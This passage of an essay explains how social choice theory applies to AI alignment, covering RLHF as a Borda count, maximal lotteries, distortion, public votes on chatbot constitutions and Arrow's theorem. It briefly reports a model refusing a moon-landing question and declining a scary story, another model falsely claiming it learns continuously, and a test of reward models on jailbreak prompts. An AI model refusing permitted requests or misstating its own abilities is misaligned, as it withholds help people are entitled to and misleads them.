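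2. So for each answer, the wins that the model predicts add up to the wins in the data: Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a,c).
3. Add ½ to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself. The left side is now F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all the answers, including a. F is the same function for every answer, and it rises as t rises.
4. If a wins more often than b in the data, F(r(a)) must be larger than F(r(b)), so r(a) must be larger than r(b).

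Borda showed that an option's score equals the number of votes it would receive across all its head-to-head contests. The total in step 2 is that number divided by the number of raters, so the reward model ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation in step 2 appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and a 2009 paper stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form.

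The result holds under these conditions:

- The raters make an unlimited number of comparisons.
- The developers choose the pairs uniformly at random.
- Each answer can have any score, whatever scores the other answers have.

If an answer wins every comparison, its best-fitting score is infinite, but a small penalty on large scores keeps it finite without changing the order. Real training meets none of the three conditions exactly. Raters see a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and one neural network has to score every answer. RLHF therefore approximates the Borda count, and a particular chatbot may depart from it.

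### Five raters and a dying father

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the result with five people who rank the colours red, green and blue. The same rankings could come from a moral question. Suppose a user writes that her father is dying and keeps asking whether he will recover, and the chatbot could give one of three answers:

- R: find out how much he wants to know, and tell him only that.
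- G: tell him he will get better.
- B: tell him plainly that he is dying.

Two raters think the plain truth would be cruel, so they rank the answers R, G, B. The other three think he has a right to the truth and that a lie would be worst, so they rank them B, R, G.

In a Borda count, R gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 points, G gets 2 × 1 = 2 and B gets 3 × 2 = 6. R wins, although three of the five raters put B first and B beats each of the others by 3 to 2.

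Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these rankings gives scores of 0.31 for R, 0 for B and −1.24 for G. The next table compares the formula's predictions with what the raters think.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| R against G | 100 per cent | 82 per cent |
| R against B | 40 per cent | 58 per cent |
| G against B | 40 per cent | 22 per cent |

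The model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer R to B. No set of scores could match all three rows, so the computer's scores match each answer's total but not the individual comparisons.

The third step of RLHF can turn this narrow win into near certainty. In the idealised case, the trained chatbot gives each answer with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty for drifting is weaker. If the three answers were equally likely at first, the trained chatbot gives R 51 per cent of the time when k is 1 and about 95 per cent of the time when k is 10.

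### Changing the winner by changing the list

If the raters never see G, they choose between R and B, and B wins by 3 to 2. Adding G, a lie that nobody ranks first, makes R win, even though no rater has changed their mind about R and B.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Gemma 2 2b, using 2,048 simulated comparisons of colours at a time. When the only options were red and blue, the RLHF-trained model almost always answered "blue". When green was added, it almost always answered "red". When they simulated three people whose rankings formed a majority cycle, the trained model gave the same colour every time, but which colour it gave was arbitrary. The experiment confirms that the theorem can describe real training, though one-word answers from a simulated population are very different from moral advice.

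The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the comparisons, because the reward model ranks answers by their chance of beating a typical answer from that pool. In the example, R scores higher than B only if the lie makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Language models easily produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the lie's share could pass that threshold by accident, much as Sophie's second switch changed her Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone still has to decide which answers are similar enough to count as copies.

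Raters who understand the system can also exploit it. If two of the three who favour B pretend to prefer the lie to R, B wins by 6 points to 5. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions a proposed defence, the Median-of-MLEs, which takes a median of fitted models so that raters have little to gain by misreporting their preferences. Galton and Moulin argued for the median on similar grounds.

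### The case for the Borda winner

R may still be the best answer to give the daughter. Nobody ranks it last, while two of the five raters think B is the worst thing she could do. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the attraction of the Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable answers over those with a narrow majority and strong opposition. A chatbot talks to people with very different moral views, so its developers have good reason to want such answers. Critics complain that, for the same reason, the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

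Sometimes the Borda order matches the order of average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases in which raters' values differ from the average only by random amounts that follow the same pattern for every answer. The match can fail when the choice of answer matters much more to one group than to the rest. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college applications, and most of its raters come from richer families. These raters prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, American government aid for students from low-income families. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer one unit less useful to each of the richer 80 per cent and twenty units more useful to each of the other 20 per cent. Mentioning it then raises average usefulness by 3.2 units, but the answer without it wins 80 per cent of the comparisons.

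This objection is more convincing for practical advice than for moral questions, where having strong feelings or a lot at stake does not make someone a better judge.

### When every rater agrees and the model does not

Even when every voter prefers one answer to another, a reward model can rank the answer they like less higher, which a true Borda count never does. This can happen because the model calculates all its scores with one formula and cannot adjust them separately.

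If a reward model looked only at an answer's length, and raters chose the shorter answer in most comparisons, it would learn to give short answers high scores. It would then rank a short, useless answer above a longer one that every rater prefers. Real reward models consider far more than length, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and others that the same failure can occur whenever the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Later work extended the result to more complex models. The proofs don't show that such failures are common.

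*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) compares training methods by the voting principles they satisfy. It lists standard RLHF as respecting unanimous preferences, which is correct only if each answer's score can vary freely. According to the paper's table, RLHF does not guarantee that the Condorcet winner wins, and adding or removing a third option can reverse its ranking of two others. None of the methods listed avoids this last problem.

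### Following head-to-head majorities

One way to make B win is to replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the example's data, B would then beat R and G every time, and R would beat G every time. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win.

An and Du describe another approach, which changes the formula for judging how well the scores fit. One version imitates the Copeland rule. Another imitates the Kemeny rule, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the raters' pairwise preferences. For the five raters, that ranking is B, R, G, which contradicts four preferences, while R, B, G contradicts five. These formulas are smooth approximations, because the real rules can jump from one winner to another when a single vote changes, which makes them hard to use in training.

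Neither rule says much about a perfect majority cycle, in which the options tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore propose maximal lotteries, which choose an answer at random, with probabilities that no majority would want to replace. Let M(y,z) be the number of people who prefer y to z minus the number who prefer z to y. A lottery that gives each answer y a probability p(y) is maximal if, for every answer z,

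Σ p(y) × M(y,z) ≥ 0

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it, so B wins with or without G on the list. Ines, Omar and Ruth's views on giving to the poor formed a cycle, so the lottery gives each option a one-third chance.

The chances are unequal when some majorities are bigger than others. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The maximal lottery then picks A four times in seven, C twice and B once. It breaks even on average against A, for instance, because it picks B one time in seven and loses by 20 votes, and picks C two times in seven and wins by 10.

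Developers can approximate a maximal lottery without listing every possible answer. Nash learning from human feedback compares the chatbot's answers with those of an opponent, often a version of the same chatbot, and trains the chatbot towards a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this training, if it works perfectly, produces a maximal lottery. Their trained model answered "blue" almost every time, whether the list had two colours or three, and chose each colour about a third of the time when the rankings formed a cycle.

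A random choice has the same drawback for moral advice as it did for driverless cars, because two daughters in the same position could get opposite advice. And when there is no cycle, the lottery gives the losing side's answer no chance, so the chatbot would recommend B every time even though two raters find it cruel.

### Reward models that report disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest making the disagreement visible with reward models that estimate how likely each possible score is for an answer. The range of likely scores is narrow when raters broadly agree, but it stays wide when some love an answer and others hate it, even if the model has unlimited data.

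They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The reward model received no information about which instruction the raters had followed. The researchers then gave it pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher.

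| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1 per cent | 68.2 per cent |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | 32.1 per cent | 66.2 per cent |
| Range of scores, judged by the low end | 13.4 per cent | 66.2 per cent |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range, not from the range alone. Judging this way penalises any answer that does badly by either of the two standards. On a moral question, it would give the most influence to whoever objects most strongly. That may be wise when raters object that an answer helps someone commit a crime, but it would also let a few raters who think all talk of death is indecent block R and B.

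### How much welfare can a rule lose?

Researchers also judge these methods by how much good they do on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each answer has a value between 0 and 1 for each person. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any policy could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that people might get only half the average value that was possible.

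They assume that a rater who values a at u(a) and b at u(b) chooses a with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))). The higher β is, the more reliably people choose what they value more. If each rater makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited raters. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this bound. For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove only that distortion cannot exceed D². They also show that for large β its worst case is at least about β, roughly double the best possible.

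| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 0.2 more | Best possible guarantee, D | Upper limit for Borda, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 per cent | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 73 per cent | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 88 per cent | 5.00 | 25.0 |

An example in which a small group has a lot at stake shows why some loss is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose that 20 per cent of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80 per cent value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The first answer is worth 0.20 on average and each of the others 0.08, but every answer wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The data therefore don't show which answer is most valuable, and if there are many answers, a guess will almost certainly be wrong.

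The penalty for drifting from the starting model can make RLHF much worse. Suppose raters mostly compare answers a and b with a popular answer c, which the starting model rarely writes. The scores for a and b then depend mainly on how each does against c, and b can score higher even though a is far better on average. The penalty keeps the chatbot from switching to c, so the chatbot ends up giving b. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with β, while Nash learning's guarantee of D still holds. They leave open how badly RLHF can do if the answers that raters compare come from the starting model.

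Asking each rater for more than one comparison could help. With only one comparison per rater, an indifferent population can't be distinguished from one split between two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell the two apart, under some assumptions about how people's values vary.

The guarantees can also improve if the chatbot gives different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves the bound of D for every group on a list at once, even when the groups overlap. Using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the method reduced the average distortion for the worst-off group to 1.08, from 1.28 under Nash learning.

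Distortion treats a moral view as a taste to satisfy. Coffee drinkers lose nothing if their neighbours get a different coffee, but a chatbot that told each group what it already believed about lying to the dying would also do very well by this measure. Halpern and colleagues note a related worry, that a personalised chatbot may reinforce the views its users already hold. Distortion also assumes that a utility of 0.8 means the same for one person as for another, which Arrow would have rejected.

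### What developers do

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects deliberately reduce raters' judgments to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. In theory this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, so chatbots trained with RLHF don't necessarily follow Borda.

The effect of taking a majority vote depends on how many people judge each pair. With one rater per pair, it has no effect. Suppose the five raters represent a large population, and developers draw a fresh group at random for every comparison. B gets a higher score than R only if the majority prefers B to R more than two thirds of the time. With three raters per pair, the majority prefers B 65 per cent of the time, so R still gets the higher score. With five per pair, the figure rises to 68 per cent, and B wins.

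The survey does not report how many raters judge each pair of answers for today's commercial chatbots, or how developers choose which answers to compare. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a given chatbot's moral advice follows Borda, Copeland or something in between. Many developers also use written principles alongside raters' choices, which changes what people are voting on. Even a developer who deliberately chose a rule would find it hard to prove that the finished chatbot follows it. An and Du include this among the 18 problems they consider unsolved.

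## Writing a chatbot's rules from public votes

RLHF combines raters' choices between answers in something close to a Borda count, and the raters never vote on a general rule. But developers also write general rules in plain language and train their chatbots to follow them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its rules a constitution, and OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. Each company has asked about a thousand members of the public what the rules should be.

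In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a language model does much of the work that human raters do in RLHF. The model reads a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", compares two answers and picks the one that fits the principle better. Anthropic then trains the chatbot using these choices.

### A thousand Americans and 275 statements

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran a public vote on principles for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the country in age, gender, income and geography (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on short statements and add their own.

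The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants submitted 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. On average, at most 139 people could have voted on each one, about a seventh of the participants.

To choose among the statements, the researchers used a score called group-aware consensus, which is meant to protect minorities. Software first sorted the participants into groups that voted alike. It found two, with 708 and 386 members. (These add up to 1,094, more than the reported number of participants.) The score of a statement s is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other:

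GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each additional group adds another share to multiply. The score ranges from 0, when at least one group has nobody who agrees, to 1, when everybody agrees. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does.

This can select different principles from a simple average. Suppose group A has 700 people and group B has 300.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants | Group-aware consensus |
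|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 99 per cent | 70 per cent | 90.3 per cent | 0.693 |
| Second | 86 per cent | 86 per cent | 86 per cent | 0.740 |

More people agree with the first statement, but the second has a higher score. The lowest qualifying score in the real exercise was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which understates how hard it was for a statement to qualify. Since neither share can be above 1, a statement needed the agreement of at least 72.3 per cent of each group. About a tenth of the participants, 107 members of the smaller group, could therefore keep a statement out by withholding their agreement, even if everyone else supported it. But the score protects only the minorities that the software identifies as groups, so twenty people with an unusual view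 and no group of their own have almost no effect on it.

The number of groups also affects the scores. If 90 per cent of group A and 80 per cent of group B agree with one statement, and the percentages are reversed for another, both statements score 0.72. If the software then splits group A into two groups with identical views, the scores become 0.648 and 0.576, which puts group A's favourite ahead. Sophie's two switches changed her Borda scores similarly.

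### The statements that were left out

The researchers set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's. They wanted the documents to be similar so that the training would work and the comparison would be fair. This was sensible for an experiment, but it meant that the length of a company's document determined how much agreement a principle needed. The median score was 0.70, below the cut-off, so more than half of the statements failed.

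Some proposed principles failed because few people liked them, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". Others divided the two groups, including one that would have the AI put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that would have it put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither qualified, so the public's constitution has no principle on which should come first. Choosing an abortion limit this way would probably have left the Act without one. A chatbot still has to answer when a user raises such a question, and without a principle to follow, it relies on the rest of its training.

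Three researchers merged the remaining statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, which produced 75 principles. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. All its principles counted equally, whether they had scored 0.73 or 0.96.

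### What the trained model did differently

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3 per cent | 72.4 per cent |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6 per cent | 85.2 per cent |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

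The last two rows are Elo scores, which chess players also use. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, so the difference in harmlessness is small, and it was only just statistically significant. (The text calls this score harmlessness, although the paper's table labels it "harmfulness".)

The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a particularly large drop for disability. Its answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. This is compatible with the public having written the constitution, since people can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

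The researchers also wrote prompts designed to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined to tell a very scary story about death, and one of its principles was to choose the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, it falsely replied that it was designed to learn continuously. Participants had supported a principle about learning from mistakes and another about being as truthful as possible.

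These examples suggest that the constitution had an effect, but the researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow specific principles.

### OpenAI asks about answers instead of principles

OpenAI took a different approach in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec.

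OpenAI then had a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Spec. The participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from data about human preferences. This training may partly explain why the model matched the participants. The Spec also leaves room for interpretation, so a different model might have ranked the answers differently.

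Two methods turned the rankings into proposed changes to the Spec, and neither used a voting rule. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, accepting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest.

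OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, describes three of the proposals.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, party or politician, unless it exploits the traits of particular people to manipulate them | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
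| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | It needed more research and safeguards |

Many participants wanted the second change and a large share wanted the third. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* bars campaign messages written for individuals or segments of the public, even if a human checks them before they go out. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for overruling participants on political content. A person who judges a single tailored message cannot see what happens when a campaign sends ten million of them. But participants could only advise OpenAI, which made the decision itself. They had no chance to hear this argument and reconsider, and OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

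Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues later published another part of the data in *CoVal* (2026). Participants had also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add criteria that nobody else rated. One scoring method for a chatbot's answer multiplies each criterion's mean rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average then counts for 5 × 2 = 10, the same as one that a single person writes and rates at 10. Hitzig and colleagues say that other ways of combining the ratings would give different scores. To check their scores against people's rankings of the answers, they averaged the positions that people gave each answer. When everyone ranks every answer, this produces the same order as a Borda count.

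### When the rule and the case disagree

Anthropic's participants voted on principles, while OpenAI's judged individual answers. These two methods can give opposite results even if everyone is honest and consistent. Suppose three people consider a rule for a chatbot and a request it has received.

| | "Help with any lawful request" | "This request is lawful" | "Help with it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh | yes | yes | yes |
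| Nora | yes | no | no |
| Sam | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Nora accepts the rule but thinks the request is unlawful. Sam thinks the request is lawful but that some lawful requests should be refused. Each of the three is consistent, but different majorities accept the rule, accept that it applies, and reject what follows from it, which is known as the discursive dilemma. The chatbot helps if the developers ask people about principles and let it draw the conclusions, but refuses if they ask about the request itself.

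The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. When propositions are logically connected like this, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- Members may hold any consistent set of judgments.
- All members count equally.
- The group decides every proposition by the same test, looking only at the votes on that proposition.
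- The group gives a yes or no on every proposition, and its answers are always consistent.

Group-aware consensus can avoid contradictions by leaving some questions unanswered. If the published sizes of the two groups are right, a statement needed the agreement of at least 82 per cent of all participants to reach the cut-off, so at most 18 per cent did not agree with it. For any five such statements, at most 5 × 18 = 90 per cent of participants did not agree with all five, which leaves at least 10 per cent who did. If those participants are consistent, the five statements are too. To extend this guarantee to all 75 principles, nearly 99 per cent of participants would have to agree with each.

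Consistency in this sense is also a modest achievement. Under the public's constitution, the AI should be as helpful as possible and as law-abiding as possible. A person can accept both principles without deciding what the AI should do when they conflict. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

OpenAI's data contain a similar conflict within a single case. One prompt came from a manager who thought women too emotional to lead and asked how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the chatbot both to state a clear moral objection and to keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. Hitzig and colleagues reduced the criteria for each prompt to at most four that were popular and compatible, and in this case they dropped both.

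### Voting on complete sets of answers

One remedy is to combine complete sets of judgments instead of voting on each proposition separately. Suppose the rule is the only possible reason for helping Hugh, Nora and Sam's user, so that four sets of answers are consistent. Each person can rank these sets from fewest to most differences from their own answers. A Borda count can then combine the rankings, with tied sets sharing the points.

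| Rule, lawful, help | Hugh | Nora | Sam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| no, yes, no | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 |
| no, no, no | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The chatbot refuses the request under both winning sets, so the group has decided what to do but is tied on the reason, which matters for the next request. The economist Franz Dietrich has developed Borda-like rules of this kind for logically connected judgments. They always choose a consistent set, but adding another proposition to the list can change the result, just as adding an option can change the result of an ordinary Borda count.

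People can also vote on a complete text. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine, which *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes as a way to help large groups find consensus statements. A language model drafts several group statements from the members' written opinions, and the system ranks the drafts with a Condorcet-type rule.

Such a rule does less to prevent divisive results than group-aware consensus does. If 51 of 100 members slightly prefer draft A to draft B, A wins, even if the other 49 find A unacceptable and all 100 could accept B. If the software put the 51 and the 49 in separate groups, A's group-aware consensus would be 0 and B's would be 1.

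### Equal approval from both sides

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed that a chatbot should answer controversial questions so that the same percentage of people on each side would call the answer fair to their view, with that percentage as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the definition precise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They first discard every answer that could be replaced by one that raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. From the rest, they choose the answer with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval of the answer, from 0 to 1.

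When few answers are available, the rule can sharply reduce one side's approval for a small gain on the other. Suppose a chatbot has only two possible answers, one with approval of 0.90 from the first side and 0.60 from the second, and the other with 0.55 and 0.62. The rule chooses the second answer, although the first side's approval falls by 0.35 and the second side's rises by only 0.02. Group-aware consensus, which multiplies the two sides' approval, would choose the first answer because its product is 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the second. Stray and colleagues note that using other measures of balance can lead to different choices in such cases, but they found similar results with several measures in their own data.

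They tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. Participants stated their position, then rated a chatbot's answer without knowing which model had written it. Answers with one short paragraph for each side did best. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percentage points, and people's approval was less than 10 points below their approval of an answer that took their own side. The models' ordinary answers leaned liberal on average, except those of Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI.

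People who disagree about abortion can therefore agree on a good description of the disagreement. This is encouraging if a chatbot only has to explain an issue. But Fisher, Appel and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. Balance also helps little when the chatbot has to act. It can give both sides' views on whether to help Hugh, Nora and Sam's user, but then it must either help or refuse.

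### Who writes the rules in 2026

The leading developers have not let public votes decide their rules. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft published a code of conduct for its AI on 14 September. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including law scholars, a California judge and a Vatican official. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic was open that its constitution does not derive from the consent of the governed. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback, but that this feedback is one of several influences on a document the company revises itself.

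A company that wanted to hold a vote would have to decide who takes part. Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, distinguishes a chatbot's users, people recruited for studies and polls, and anyone who chooses to report a problem. These groups can want different things. At a workshop that Dai organised in August, one speaker presented polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Studies also tend to recruit people who will work for about $10 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in 30 American states.

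The votes described above already depended on such choices. Huang and colleagues invited only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. They cite a March 2023 poll in which 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. Most of the other 42 per cent would have failed the filter, although a chatbot may also affect their jobs and their children's schools.

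In June 2026, Frazier proposed a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would assess the drafts and help prepare the training material, which would give it some of the influence that the organisers had over the Irish Assembly's ballot.

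Members would choose between complete documents, so they could not create a contradictory one by voting on its parts. But later councils could amend the constitutions, and separate votes on amendments would bring back the discursive dilemma.

Frazier describes his proposal as a brief sketch and does not say how the council would vote. If each member voted for three drafts and the top three won, 51 members who agreed could choose all three constitutions. Under the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses to elect its parliament, any 26 members who ranked the same draft first would guarantee its selection. The voting method would largely determine whether the three constitutions reflected three moral outlooks or one.

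## Whether the disagreement between rules leaves any collective view

If the voting method can determine whether Frazier's council chooses three moral outlooks or one, it is hard to say what the council thinks. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker used problems of this kind to argue that election results depend too much on the voting rule for anyone to treat them as the will of the people. He relied heavily on a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

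### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked which rules can turn people's rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions he wanted such a rule to meet:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, which may contain ties but no cycles.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
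- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks x against y depends only on how each member ranks x against y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose preferences the group always follows, whatever the others think.

Majority voting meets all five when there are two options. Arrow proved that no rule meets them all when there are three or more.

To see why, call a set of members decisive if the group ranks one option above another whenever all of them do, whatever the options are and whatever everyone else thinks. By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. Now take any decisive set with at least two members, split it into two parts, and suppose people rank three options like this:

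| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| One part | A, B, C |
| The other part | B, C, A |
| Everyone else | C, A, B |

Both parts prefer B to C, so the group ranks B above C. If the group also ranks A above C, it agrees with the part in the first row against everyone else, since nobody else prefers A to C. If it doesn't, then B, which is above C, must also be above A, and the group agrees with the part in the second row against everyone else, since nobody else prefers B to A. Either way, the group's ranking of some pair of options follows one part against everyone else, and by independence it will do so whenever people divide on that pair in the same way.

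That part also decides other pairs. Suppose the first row prevailed on A against C. Its members now rank A, C, B, while everyone else puts C first and ranks A and B as they like. The group puts A above C, and C above B because everyone does, so it must put A above B, whatever the others think of those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs. The smaller set is therefore decisive too, and splitting it repeatedly eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

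The rankings in the table form the same kind of cycle as those of Ines, Omar and Ruth. Arrow in effect showed that the problem Condorcet found in majority voting reappears somewhere in every rule that uses only rankings.

### What each rule gives up

| Rule | What gives way |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Independence |
| Borda count | Independence |
| Pairwise majority voting | Social ordering, because majorities can form a cycle |
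| Median | Unrestricted domain, because it needs single-peaked views |
| Arithmetic mean | The restriction to rankings, because it needs numbers that are comparable between people |

Among the 25 people who disagreed about giving to the poor, 10 per cent overtook 0 per cent under plurality once the 50 per cent option was removed, although nobody had changed their preference between 10 and 0. Plurality can also fail weak Pareto, because two options that nobody ranks first tie with no votes, even if everyone prefers one to the other.

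An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the Borda count violates independence. One person ranks four options Y, X, Z, W, six people rank them X, Z, W, Y, and eight rank them Z, X, Y, W. Z wins with 37 points to 36 for X. If the first person submits X, Y, W, Z instead, X wins by 37 to 36, although nobody has changed which of X and Z they rank higher.

The first person prefers X to Z, so they benefit from the false ranking. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, false rankings can benefit people under every rule except dictatorship that always picks one winner from three or more possible winners. Moulin proved that the median avoids this only when views are single-peaked.

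It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A tactical voter has to know a lot about how others will vote, and under some rules even a computer would struggle to work out the best insincere ballot. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees also argue that some tactical voting is harmless. For example, Ralph Nader's supporters who voted for Al Gore in the 2000 American presidential election really preferred Gore to George W. Bush.

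### Is independence a reasonable demand?

Arrow described his conditions as value judgments, and independence is the one critics reject most often. He illustrated it with a candidate who dies after the votes are in. It seems right that preferences about the dead candidate should not affect the choice among the living, but the condition also excludes information about options still available. The political scientist Gerry Mackie points out that it would make voters' opinions of Nader irrelevant to whether they collectively preferred Gore to Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, adds that almost all participants in experiments on social choice rejected the condition in concrete cases.

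The best argument for independence is that rules without it are easier to manipulate, as the example of the 15 voters shows. That is a good reason to want independence in a parliament, but a weaker one when the voters are moral theories, because there is no strategic voting to prevent.

Another response is to ask people for more than a ranking. Amartya Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help unless those strengths can be compared between people. A less demanding method is for members to grade each policy as good, acceptable or wrong, and for the group to rank policies by their median grade. With an odd number of members, this meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, because a policy's median grade does not depend on the other policies. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem did not cover grades.

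But the members have to mean the same thing by "wrong". Michael Morreau proved in 2016 that if people's thresholds for awarding grades can differ greatly, the grades contain no more information than the rankings, and a result much like Arrow's applies again. This could easily happen with moral views, since a strict person may call something "wrong" that a lenient person with the same ranking would call "regrettable".

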